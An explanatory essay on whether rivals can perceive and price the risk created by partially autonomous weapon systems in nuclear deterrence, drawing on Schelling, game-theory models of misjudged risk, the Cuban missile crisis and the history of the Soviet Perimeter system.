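# Whether rivals can perceive and price the risk created by partially autonomous AI systems

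## How a threat can rest on chance, and what a rival must estimate

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep another state from doing something, and compellence is the use of a threat to make a state do something or stop what it has already begun. Either works only if the threat is credible, meaning that the other side believes it. Between states with nuclear weapons, a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because the state that carried it out would be destroyed along with its victim. The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten to raise the risk of one by letting a crisis slip partly out of its control. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance.

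A weapon or launch system that acts partly by itself is one way to give up some control. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, in the 1980s, before modern AI. In newer systems, training on data may shape behavior that engineers once set with written rules. The threat works only if the rival estimates the danger roughly correctly. Leaders who underestimate it may fail to avoid it, and leaders who overestimate it may strike first out of fear. It is an open question whether learned software makes such mistakes more likely, both for rivals and for the people who run the systems.

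### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. The same army backs both commitments, so the rival has to judge intention, which a government cannot prove by stating it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg traced the problem to what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and listed four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem irrational.

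As early as 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened an automatic response when he warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, retelling the scene, remarked that Khrushchev may not have had the rockets at the time. Because anybody can claim that a response is automatic, a rival needs more than the claim itself to believe it.

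### A risk in place of a certainty

Schelling argued that a threatener usually has to say that it will act. If it says only that it may act, it admits that it will still have a choice, and the rival can guess how it will choose when the moment comes. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. A false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic or a misreading of the enemy could turn a crisis into a war that neither government wants, and the danger grows as forces go on alert. The rival can therefore take the threat seriously without believing that either government would choose war, as long as it believes that its own next move would make an unintended war more likely.

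In his purest example, which is imaginary, a small box holds a roulette wheel and a device certain to provoke total war. He sets it running, tells the Russians the odds, shows them that he cannot stop it, and lets the wheel spin once a day until they comply. This is compellence, so the danger starts at once and lasts until the rival gives in. The odds therefore have to be low, or the box may go off before the rival has had time to obey. In ordinary deterrence, he wrote, nothing happens unless the rival disobeys, so an oversized threat is merely superfluous. That holds where a person has to decide to act, but a machine that can misfire without any provocation carries some of the same risk as the box, even when it is used for deterrence.

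A low chance of war also limits the expected harm from a mistake. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the rival goes ahead anyway, both still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

Schelling left some doubt about how precisely the rival must know the odds. The box has exact odds, and the Russians know them. Elsewhere he compared the brink of war to an irregular slope, where neither the person standing on it nor the onlookers can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is. But they must be able to see that there is a slope, because he defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". A government cannot create such a risk by announcing it. Declaring that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today would impress nobody. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping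 control. In "The Manipulation of Risk", another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he described two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground may give way, and the other can see him do it.

### Veto, full automation and the ground between

Suppose a government wants a machine to back its threat to strike if a rival crosses a border. It could keep a human veto, so that sensors track the crossing and software recommends a strike, but an officer must approve it. This is the safest of the possible designs, but it makes the weakest threat because the rival can reason that the officer will refuse for fear of retaliation.

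Under full automation, nobody can intervene once the system is on. Schelling explained its appeal with a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it. When both sides dread the collision, the side that has left this last chance to the other often has the advantage. An officer with a veto still holds that chance, whereas full automation leaves it to the rival, who must stop or face disaster. Some French commentators of the time proposed putting France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control for much the same reason. But one misjudgement by the rival, or one fault in the machine, then brings on the whole disaster. Schelling thought such a commitment could be sane only if the other side understood the consequences and had control over itself.

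A partially autonomous system takes some steps towards using force by itself, while people keep some power to start, limit or stop it. It might launch armed drones when it detects a crossing and give a crew ninety seconds to call them back. The crew will probably manage it, but they may misread the screen, lose the radio link or trust the machine too readily. The chance of disaster is therefore greater than with a dependable veto and smaller than with none, and a threat that leaves something to chance depends on this intermediate risk.

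The roulette box has a wheel with known odds, but in a partially autonomous system the chance comes from sensors, software and tired people, and the odds aren't known in advance. A visible crew also invites the rival to wait and see whether they will lose their nerve. Schelling noted that a more automatic mechanism may therefore be less risky, since it gives the enemy less incentive to prolong the danger by testing the threatener's intentions.

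### Written rules and learned behaviour

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote. A simple one might fire if two separate radars track the same object, the object crosses a set line, and nobody cancels within two minutes. Its owner could show the rival that rule. The rival might suspect that the installed rule is different, and the radars could still fail, but both sides would know which acts to avoid.

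A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers give a program many recorded or simulated situations along with the answers they want, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs match the answers well enough. The trained system might score how likely an approaching aircraft is to be hostile, from 0 to 1, with an instruction to fire above 0.9. The owner can publish that instruction too, but a rival learns little from it, because no document lists the situations that produce a score above 0.9. Those situations depend on the internal numbers, which nobody can simply read as a set of conditions. Engineers find the triggers by testing, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Tests may miss what happens in a crisis between nuclear powers, because such crises are rare and the opponent may be changing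 its behaviour on purpose. Retraining can also change the triggers while the published instruction stays the same.

Rule-based programs and learned systems differ in predictability only by degree. Large rule-based programs contain faults that their authors never foresaw, and engineers can run a learned system through millions of simulated encounters to gather statistics about its behaviour, even when nobody can explain that behaviour. A rival normally has neither the program nor the statistics.

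### What the rival has to estimate

Conditional risk is the chance of disaster if the rival does what it was warned not to do. Baseline risk is the chance of disaster even if the rival holds back, for example through a malfunction or a false alarm. Only the gap between the two gives the rival a reason to hold back, and how large the gap must be depends on the stakes. In a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells argued similarly that the risk of mechanical failure is irrelevant to coercion because it exists with or without the threat.

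To estimate either risk, the rival needs answers to four questions.

- Does the system exist, and is it switched on? A government can boast of a machine it does not have, or hide one that it does.
- What sets it off? Leaders who do not know which act the system responds to cannot steer clear of that act.
- How often does it err? False alarms raise the baseline risk, while a tendency to miss real incursions lowers the conditional risk.
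- Can people stop it in time? That depends on minutes, on communications, and on whether the crew would doubt the machine at all.

Mistakes in the answers compound. Suppose the rival estimates a one-half chance that the system is on, a one-fifth chance that an incursion would then set it off, and a one-half chance that the crew would fail to stop it. Leaving aside other routes to war, the conditional risk is 5 per cent. If each true figure is twice as high, the risk is 40 per cent.

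A risk is legible if outsiders can estimate it roughly correctly from what they can observe. Otherwise they may err through overconfidence, acting on an estimate that is too low, or through panic, taking a drastic step such as striking first on an estimate that is too high. Schelling described how fear can feed on itself when an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Leaders who overestimate how ready a machine is to fire have a similar motive to destroy it first.

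A rival can learn only a little about the risk from past crises. Schelling observed that someone who survives a single play of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe. A system with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster in each crisis would get through ten crises unharmed about 60 per cent of the time, and a system with a one-in-a-hundred chance would do so about 90 per cent of the time. Ten crises without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which system the rival faces. The system's owner is also unlikely to disclose the risk. Schelling did not expect any government to advertise to an enemy that it was prone to false alarms and disastrous errors, and he thought public relations alone would prevent this.

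### The objection that leaders still choose

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in the article that the roundtable discussed, object that an accident does not start a nuclear war, because somebody has to decide to launch in response, even if the accident was itself a nuclear explosion. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988, both at tense moments, and no war followed between the states concerned. Pauly and McDermott replace the slope at the cliff's edge with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps hurt, and can still decide whether to climb back up.

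Pauly and McDermott argue that chance enters a crisis in three ways. The first, and the familiar one, is accidents, which are insufficient alone. Second, leaders may lose control of themselves through fear, anger or a wish for revenge, or may act on a false alarm. Third, they may lose control of others, such as a commander who already has authority to fire or an enemy whose limits they have unknowingly crossed. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the people making the decisions, and Pauly and McDermott conclude that crises are even less stable than the older theory implied.

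Schelling gave people a larger role than this criticism allows. He wrote of panic, madness and decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room, but he ruled out a calm choice to begin a suicidal war. Pauly and McDermott make an exception for a doomsday device, which would retaliate with no further human decision. A partially autonomous system can come closer to that exception, depending on its design, by carrying out steps that they assign to leaders or by leaving leaders too little time to take them. After a drone has shot down an aircraft, a president still has to decide what to do next, but a system that could release nuclear weapons after losing contact with the capital might leave no chance for such a decision. For most systems, then, the rival has to judge the leaders' temperament as well as the software's error rate.

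Psychological evidence also suggests that leaders tend to overrate their own control over events. Pauly and McDermott, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that leaders also tend to see an adversary as more united and disciplined than it is. Joshua Rovner, writing in Hymans and colleagues' roundtable, argued that a reputation for competence therefore undermines a threat that depends on accidents. This bias favours overconfidence before an accident, but afterwards it could lead people who think a rival incapable of blunders to mistake a blunder for an attack. Rovner also found it hard to name cases in which such threats had succeeded. Pauly and McDermott accepted much of this in their response, but thought the net effect still unclear.

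### Whether wars begin by accident

Some historians doubt the premise that war can start by accident. For decades the standard example was 1914, when mobilisation timetables supposedly forced unwilling governments to fight. As Hymans and colleagues recount, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued around the end of the Cold War that this "loss of control" has little basis in the record. On his reading, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace and decided to let events take their course. That reading remains contested, but Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, also reports that modern research points to deliberate choices in 1914, and complains that theories of deterrence still rely on accidental war.

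Details of the July crisis support the sceptics. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, governments put the political need to look like the defender ahead of the military gains from a sudden strike. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no chance incident could make France seem the aggressor. The historian Stephen Schuker argued in Time in 2014 that impersonal forces do not cause war without human agency. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) make a similar argument about the Taiwan Strait. They expect a military mishap there to serve as a pretext for war rather than a cause.

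This is a serious reason to keep estimates of accidental war low, but it does less to undermine the threat that leaves something to chance. That threat requires a rival who fears losing control, even if no past war began that way. Poincaré's order reduced the risk of an incident, but it also shows that he feared one enough to pull back his own army. Mobilisation in 1914 also took days and required people to give orders. A system that acts within minutes, without a new order, removes some of the opportunities those governments had to choose, though this difference has not yet been tested in a great-power war. The sceptics' view can itself affect deterrence. Leaders who are sure that wars never start by accident will put the conditional risk near zero whatever the other side has built, so a real danger will not deter them.

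## A worked model of misjudged risk

Simple arithmetic shows how misjudging the danger changes what a rival does. Suppose a state warns a rival not to cross some line and backs the warning with a partially autonomous system. The rival can cross the line, wait, or strike first to disable the system. If it crosses, it gains G but faces a risk q of a disaster in which it would lose L. If it waits, it gains nothing and still faces a baseline risk r of the same disaster. If it strikes first, it takes a fixed loss C and removes the danger.

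On average, the rival can expect these payoffs:

- Crossing: G − qL
- Waiting: −rL
- Striking first: −C

The rival does better by waiting than by crossing if −rL > G − qL, which rearranges to (q − r)L > G. The difference between the two risks, multiplied by the loss, must exceed the gain, so baseline risk alone does not deter crossing. Baseline risk does affect whether the rival strikes first, because the rival prefers waiting to striking first only while rL is below C.

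### One machine, four estimates

Let G be 5, L 100 and C 10. The rival then holds back only if crossing adds more than 5 percentage points of risk, and prefers a first strike to waiting if the baseline risk is above 10 per cent. Suppose the true conditional risk is 8 per cent and the true baseline risk is 1 per cent. The table gives the payoffs the rival expects under four beliefs.

| Believed q and r | Crossing | Waiting | Striking first | Choice |
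|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 1% (correct) | −3 | −1 | −10 | Waits |
| 3% and 1% | +2 | −1 | −10 | Crosses |
| 30% and 15% | −25 | −15 | −10 | Strikes first |
| 20% and 18% | −15 | −18 | not possible | Crosses |

A rival with the right figures waits. An overconfident rival puts the conditional risk at 3 per cent when it is really 8 per cent, so it expects to gain by crossing and does so. A rival that panics believes the risk is 30 per cent if it crosses and 15 per cent if it waits. It expects to lose 15 even by waiting, so it accepts a loss of 10 to attack the machine, although the real chance of the machine harming it if it waited was only 1 per cent.

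In the last row the rival is badly frightened but crosses anyway, because it cannot disable the machine and thinks that crossing adds only two points to a danger it already faces. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) point out in *We haven't got but one more day* that every threat needs an implicit assurance that the harm will not follow if the other side complies. They suggest that this assurance may have been weak in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If Soviet leaders feared that President Kennedy could not control generals such as Curtis LeMay, who still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union had backed down, they had nothing to gain by giving in.

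A less reliable system can therefore be a weaker deterrent even when the rival judges its risk correctly. Suppose a fault raises the true risk to 12 per cent if the rival crosses and to 8 per cent if it does not. Both sides are in more danger, but crossing adds only four percentage points, so a well-informed rival crosses. An owner who wants to deter the rival does better to reduce false alarms than to let all types of error increase.

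Suppose instead that the rival misjudges both risks by the same factor. It crosses once its estimates fall below about 71 per cent of the true figures, but it strikes first only if they are more than ten times too high. With these numbers, a much smaller mistake leads the rival to cross than to strike first. The size of this difference depends on C, the loss from a first strike. If C were 2 instead of 10, the rival would strike first once its estimates were more than double the true risks.

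### What the model leaves out

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. The beliefs are invented too, although survey experiments have tried to measure such beliefs for automated threats. The model assumes that the rival is one person who decides once and that a first strike always works, and it leaves out every other route to war. If the strike had a one-in-ten chance of failing and causing the disaster, its expected loss would rise from 10 to 20, and the panicking rival in the table would wait instead of striking.

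The rival may also lose more by waiting than the model assumes. In *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), Robert Jervis argued that defenders usually imagine a challenger tempted by gains, when the challenger often expects grave losses if it does nothing. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both chose to fight the United States because they thought that holding back would erode positions they already had. If the rival in the worked example expected a loss of 4 from holding back, crossing would have to add more than nine points of risk to deter it. Crossing actually adds seven, so the rival would cross even if it estimated the risk correctly.

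### A range instead of a number

So far each rival has had a single estimate of the risk, right or wrong. When the system is opaque, a rival is more likely to have a range. This is ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probability itself, as when a gambler knows that a die is loaded but not how. Suppose the rival's analysts can say only that the baseline risk is between 1 and 15 per cent and the conditional risk between 2 and 30 per cent, and that the two are either both high or both low.

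Three rivals that have read the same report can each choose a different option. A cautious rival might judge each option by its worst estimate. It then expects −25 from crossing and −15 from waiting, so it strikes first, which yields −10. An optimistic rival, judging by the best estimates, expects 3 from crossing and −1 from waiting, so it crosses. A third rival that takes the middle of each range, 16 and 8 per cent, expects −11 from crossing and −8 from waiting, so it waits. More generally, a rival waits if it gives the worst estimates between about 29 and 64 per cent of the weight and the best estimates the rest. If it gives the worst estimates less weight than that, it crosses, and if it gives them more, it strikes first.

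The cautious rival and the optimist need different evidence. The cautious rival would wait if it were sure that the baseline risk was no higher than 5 per cent, even if it knew no more about the conditional risk. The optimist would be restrained by evidence that the conditional risk is above 6 per cent. An owner who demonstrates only that its machine is safe in peacetime may therefore calm the cautious rival, but does nothing to correct the optimist's overconfidence.

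Estimates do vary this widely among well-placed people, even on the same side. During the Cuban missile crisis, American estimates of the chance of war differed by a factor of up to 500. As Dixit and colleagues recount, Kennedy put the chance at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and writers attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group on the crisis, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because they thought American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures were right, because he and other junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

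### When the rival sees the commitment imperfectly

Before the rival can estimate either risk, it has to know that the system exists and is switched on. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a simple game in which a leader chooses a firm or a soft move and a follower then yields or resists. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

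| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader firm | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader soft | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, she yields to a firm leader and resists a soft one. The leader therefore plays firm and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower gets a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain the leader has played firm, she must treat a "soft" signal as a mistake, so she yields whatever the signal. But then the leader can play soft and collect 6.40, so this pair of choices is not stable. The only stable pair of definite choices (an equilibrium in pure strategies) has the leader playing soft and the follower resisting whatever she sees.

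The same reasoning applies to an automated weapon. A rival that was quite sure the weapon was armed would dismiss a satellite photograph suggesting otherwise. The owner could then leave it switched off, avoiding the danger of an accident, and still deter the rival. A rival that understands this incentive has no reason to be so sure the weapon is armed.

Van Damme and Hurkens's reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. If the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In Huck and Müller's version with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays firm 99 per cent of the time. A follower who sees "firm" always yields. When she sees "soft", a false signal and a soft leader are equally likely,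 so she yields only about half the time. That is just enough resistance to stop the leader from playing soft more often. The leader still earns about 4.78 on average, almost the full value of commitment, and about 4.60 even with 10 per cent noise.

When students played the game for money, their behaviour ended up closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction than to Bagwell's. With 1 per cent noise, 19 of 20 leaders were playing firm by the fifth round. With 10 per cent noise, only 7 of 20 played firm at first, but 14 did by the fifth round. In a longer session, 9 of 11 did in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and leaders learned to expect this.

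The opening round is a closer comparison to a nuclear crisis than the later rounds, because governments in a crisis do not get ten rounds of practice with full feedback. A clearly noticeable level of noise did discourage commitment in that round. With no noise, 15 of 20 leaders had played firm from the start. Unlike a rival watching somebody else's software, the students also knew exactly how often the signal would be wrong.

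Later papers differ on whether commitment keeps its value when observation is imperfect or costly. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in most games at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach under perfect observation approximately survives a little noise. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games a small cost of looking harms commitment as much as complete secrecy does. A follower who already expects the leader to commit has no reason to pay for a look, and the leader then has no reason to commit. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, examined contests in which the follower chooses how much to spend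 on a sharper signal, as intelligence agencies do, and found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. These results suggest that a deterrent threat can still work when the evidence for it is imperfect, provided that the rival keeps looking and believes most of what it sees.

### Orders that the rival cannot read

A state can also commit itself by handing the decision to someone else, such as a commander with orders to fire. The rival may know about the commander but not the orders. Economists have studied this problem through contracts between a principal, who sets the terms, and an agent, who acts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract outsiders cannot see cannot commit the principal if everyone knows that the two want the same things and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do the job. Outsiders then expect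 the agent to do whatever the principal would have done.

Katz thought that these conditions would usually not hold. A principal may write contract terms only to motivate the agent or to share risk, and those terms can have the side effect of binding the agent in dealings with outsiders. A military example might be an air-defence system that its owner automated because human crews were too slow against a mass attack. A rival that cannot inspect the software may still believe that the system is automated, because it can see why the owner needed automation.

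Much depends on whether the owner can change the orders later. Once the rival has crossed the line, a state and its agent would both gain by cancelling an order that will hurt them both, and a rival that foresees this will ignore the order. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, showed that a hidden contract can survive the chance to renegotiate if the party who must approve the change cannot see what the opponent did, because that party may suspect a trick and refuse. The result held in a simple bargaining game but failed in another game they tried. An owner who can secretly retrain or switch off a learned system faces few such obstacles, so the rival has less reason to think that the owner has bound itself.

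### When both sides adjust to the danger

Only the rival makes a choice in the worked model. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) treated a nuclear crisis as a contest in which both sides raise a shared risk until one of them finds it intolerable or events get out of control. He defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail. The rival in the worked example, which faces a 1 per cent risk even if it waits, has a resolve of 6 per cent.

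Powell argued that there is no crisis if both states know which of them is more resolute. The weaker side can see that it will have to give way eventually, so it gives way before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. An opaque weapon adds doubt about how much risk each step carries to the existing doubt about how much risk the other side will bear.

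Resolve and behaviour change with the stakes. Powell concluded that a national missile defence would probably raise the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States unless it was extremely effective, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis. They would not need to be overconfident in the defence for this to happen. In the worked model, if protection cut the rival's loss from 100 to 60, crossing would have to add more than eight points of risk to deter the rival, and the true figures would no longer be enough.

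In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) made the strongest claim of this kind, which he called the neutrality of escalation. He argued that players offset changes in the risk by changing how far they escalate. A state willing to run a total risk of about 10 per cent can hold out for ten days if each day of a crisis carries a 1 per cent risk, or for five days if each carries 2 per cent. If he is right, a more accident-prone machine would shorten crises without making war more likely, because the total risk would stay about the same.

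The offset works only if the players notice the change. A state that still believes the daily risk is 1 per cent, and holds out for ten days when it is actually 2 per cent, runs a total risk of about 18 per cent. Nalebuff's claim is therefore reassuring about risks that both sides can see, but much less so about those created by a software update that only one side knows of.

States can also adjust in ways that are unwelcome for other reasons. In Powell's later *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force brings more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argued that danger can instead encourage aggression, because finishing quickly is the surest way to avoid an accident. In his model, a war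 has a steady hazard of turning nuclear, which is higher when launch decisions are more automated, and a separate hazard of ending by ordinary means. The chance of a nuclear ending is the nuclear hazard divided by the sum of the two. If the nuclear hazard is 2 per cent a day and the ordinary hazard is 20 per cent, that chance is about 9 per cent. If one side uses overwhelming force and raises the ordinary hazard to 50 per cent, the chance falls below 4 per cent.

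Schram also found that greater nuclear instability can cause deterrence to fail more often. Higher risk makes war worse for the defender too, and a challenger has less to fear if it thinks the defender will no longer dare to respond. The same applies to any partially autonomous system that its owner still has to switch on, because the more the owner fears the system, the less a rival should expect the owner to use it.

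### Mistakes about the damage, and mistakes that suit someone

Jervis separated expected punishment into its perceived severity and probability, and showed that states misjudge both. In 1941 Japan's leaders were certain that an attack on Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States. However, many expected the fighting to stay limited and end in a settlement, so they judged the probability correctly and greatly underestimated the loss.

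The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. As Jervis describes, they expected German bombers to devastate London at the outbreak of war, and they overestimated the damage per ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Germany had neither the plans nor the aircraft to do this. Jervis called the result self-deterrence, because Britain was deterred by a largely imagined danger. In the worked model, a rival that multiplied L by 25 would refuse to cross if crossing added as little as a quarter of a percentage point of risk. It would also strike first at the true baseline risk of 1 per cent, if it could do so at a cost of 10.

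British officials had based the estimate on a handful of raids on London in the First World War, and nobody commissioned a competing study. Jervis thought the error lasted because it was useful. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could cite the figures as a reason to avoid war, and opponents as a reason to rearm. An agency that assesses a rival's automated weapons today may have similar interests in the answer, and it has less hard evidence to correct its mistakes if the system is opaque. Jervis considered mistakes about damage probably less important than mistakes about whether the other side will act, though he admitted that scholars knew remarkably little about how leaders judge whether it will.

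### A number for the Cuban missile crisis

To apply these ideas to a real case, Dixit and colleagues modelled the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis (16 to 28 October 1962) as a slow game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each day both sides decide whether to concede. If neither does, there is a chance of catastrophe, which grows each day. Each side's payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for conceding. Its payoff from catastrophe is between −10 and 0, with every value equally likely, and only that side knows it. One leader in ten would therefore never concede, because catastrophe would be no worse for him than conceding.

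The solution works backwards from the last day. On each day, any leader whose dread of catastrophe exceeds that day's threshold concedes, leaving only tougher leaders. The table gives some of the daily risks that Dixit and colleagues assumed and the resulting total risk.

| October 1962 | Assumed risk that day if neither side concedes | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16: Kennedy learns of the missiles | 1% | 1% |
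| 22: Kennedy's televised speech | 10% | 19% |
| 24: blockade begins | 20% | 30% |
| 26: Khrushchev's conciliatory letter | 50% | 46% |
| 27: American spy plane shot down | 75% | 53% |
| 28: Khrushchev announces withdrawal | 100% | 58% |

The figure of 58 per cent depends on the daily risks in the middle column, which Dixit and colleagues call informed guesses. They varied the highest possible cost of catastrophe from 5 to 20 and found little change, but this does not test the daily risks. Two of their choices probably push the result up. Kennedy's 20 per cent seems to have been his estimate for the whole crisis, but the model uses it as the risk of a single day without a concession. The model also sets the risk on the last day at 100 per cent, which treats the planned American attack on Cuba as certain catastrophe. The total is an average over all the leaders who might have been in charge,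 and the real ones may have been more cautious. The Soviet leadership had decided as early as 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, but the Americans did not know this. The calculation is better evidence of how quickly moderate daily risks add up than of how close the world came to war.

Dixit and colleagues also inferred that, for both sides to hold out as long as they did, they must have either been very tough or underestimated the danger until the last two days. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, and an opponent at the time could not easily have done so either. Some of the evidence favours underestimation. Khrushchev seems to have hardened his demands on 26 October partly because the US Navy was enforcing the blockade gently. This restraint was meant to prevent an accident, but it may have persuaded him that he had more time.

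Less gentle behaviour could have the opposite effect. Jervis thought that the US Navy's unauthorised harassment of Soviet submarines probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. According to Dixit and colleagues, the crew of a submarine that had been warned to surface on 27 October considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know the submarine carried one. Three officers had to agree to fire it, and one refused.

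## The Soviet Perimeter system and the problem of a secret threat

The Soviet Union built Perimeter out of fear of a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill the country's leaders and cut their links to the missile force before they could order retaliation. Work began in the 1970s and the system entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). Khrushchev's successors did not tell the Americans about this largely automatic system, although he had boasted to Harriman in 1959 of an automatic response that he may not have had.

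### From warning to launch

Perimeter's most unusual parts are its command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast a launch order to the nuclear missiles they fly over. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, stresses that they are only one of several channels for that order. His account, *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), and that of the American analyst Bruce Blair, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), agree on most of the sequence:

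1. The leadership or the General Staff sends a preliminary command. It launches nothing, but it enables command posts to send a launch order later. Blair writes that it contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles. People take this step.
2. Sensors automatically look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Other equipment automatically checks whether the link to the General Staff has gone dead.
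4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, authority to order a launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Once the order goes out, machines do the rest. Command missiles take off and transmit for about half an hour, and the surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews.

According to an account on the political website Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers in the bunker had a checklist. They had to confirm that the switch was on, that the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were cut, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

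The main dispute is over how much these officers decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. His source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. According to Khodorkovsky, Yarynich later made clear that the final decision belonged to the people in the bunker.

Confusion over names makes the dispute look worse than it is. Western writers often use "Dead Hand" for the whole of Perimeter, but some Soviet insiders used it for an extra trigger that would fire the command missiles on sensor readings alone. Viktor Surikov designed that trigger with his subordinates. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-sponsored study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the design on the advice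 of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and that it "was never realized". But the interviewer noted that Korobushin had told him months earlier that the system existed.

Other witnesses in the same study also disagree. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others, including Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, said the Soviet Union had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis. In Kataev's account, summarised in *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010), leaders first had to unblock a no-fire mechanism. A flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density could then launch a command missile.

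A memo from 1985 is stronger evidence than these memories. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee department responsible for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received adequate attention. He is unlikely to have written this if such a system had been in operation. Podvig's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which quotes the memo, concluded that the Soviet Union never built one. Twenty years later, Podvig gave a slightly different account, in which the system was capable of an automatic mode in the 1980s but the Soviets did not operate it that way. This probably means that the system could have run without the officers but the high command chose to keep them.

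The accounts also differ on when the leaders would switch the system on. Podvig says that they would normally send the preliminary command only after detecting a missile attack. Blair and Kataev describe leaders activating it in a crisis, possibly before any attack. A faulty sensor or a broken cable is far less likely to cause trouble if the system is on for twenty minutes than if it is on for two weeks.

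### What the United States knew, and when

American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter without recognising it. On 13 November 1984 the Soviets launched a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The Americans tracked both missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, but by Blair's account the test looked unremarkable to them.

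Blair made the system public in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details, so parts of the US government knew something about it by then. Hines had also heard about the sensor trigger from Korobushin and Surikov before the article appeared. It is unclear how much American officials had understood before the Soviet Union collapsed.

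Knowledge of Perimeter spread slowly even after Blair's article appeared in 1993. James Woolsey was director of the CIA at the time. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson told him about the system years later, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to the ABC News article *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* A former intelligence chief may have reasons to feign surprise, so the remark proves little about what the CIA had in its files.

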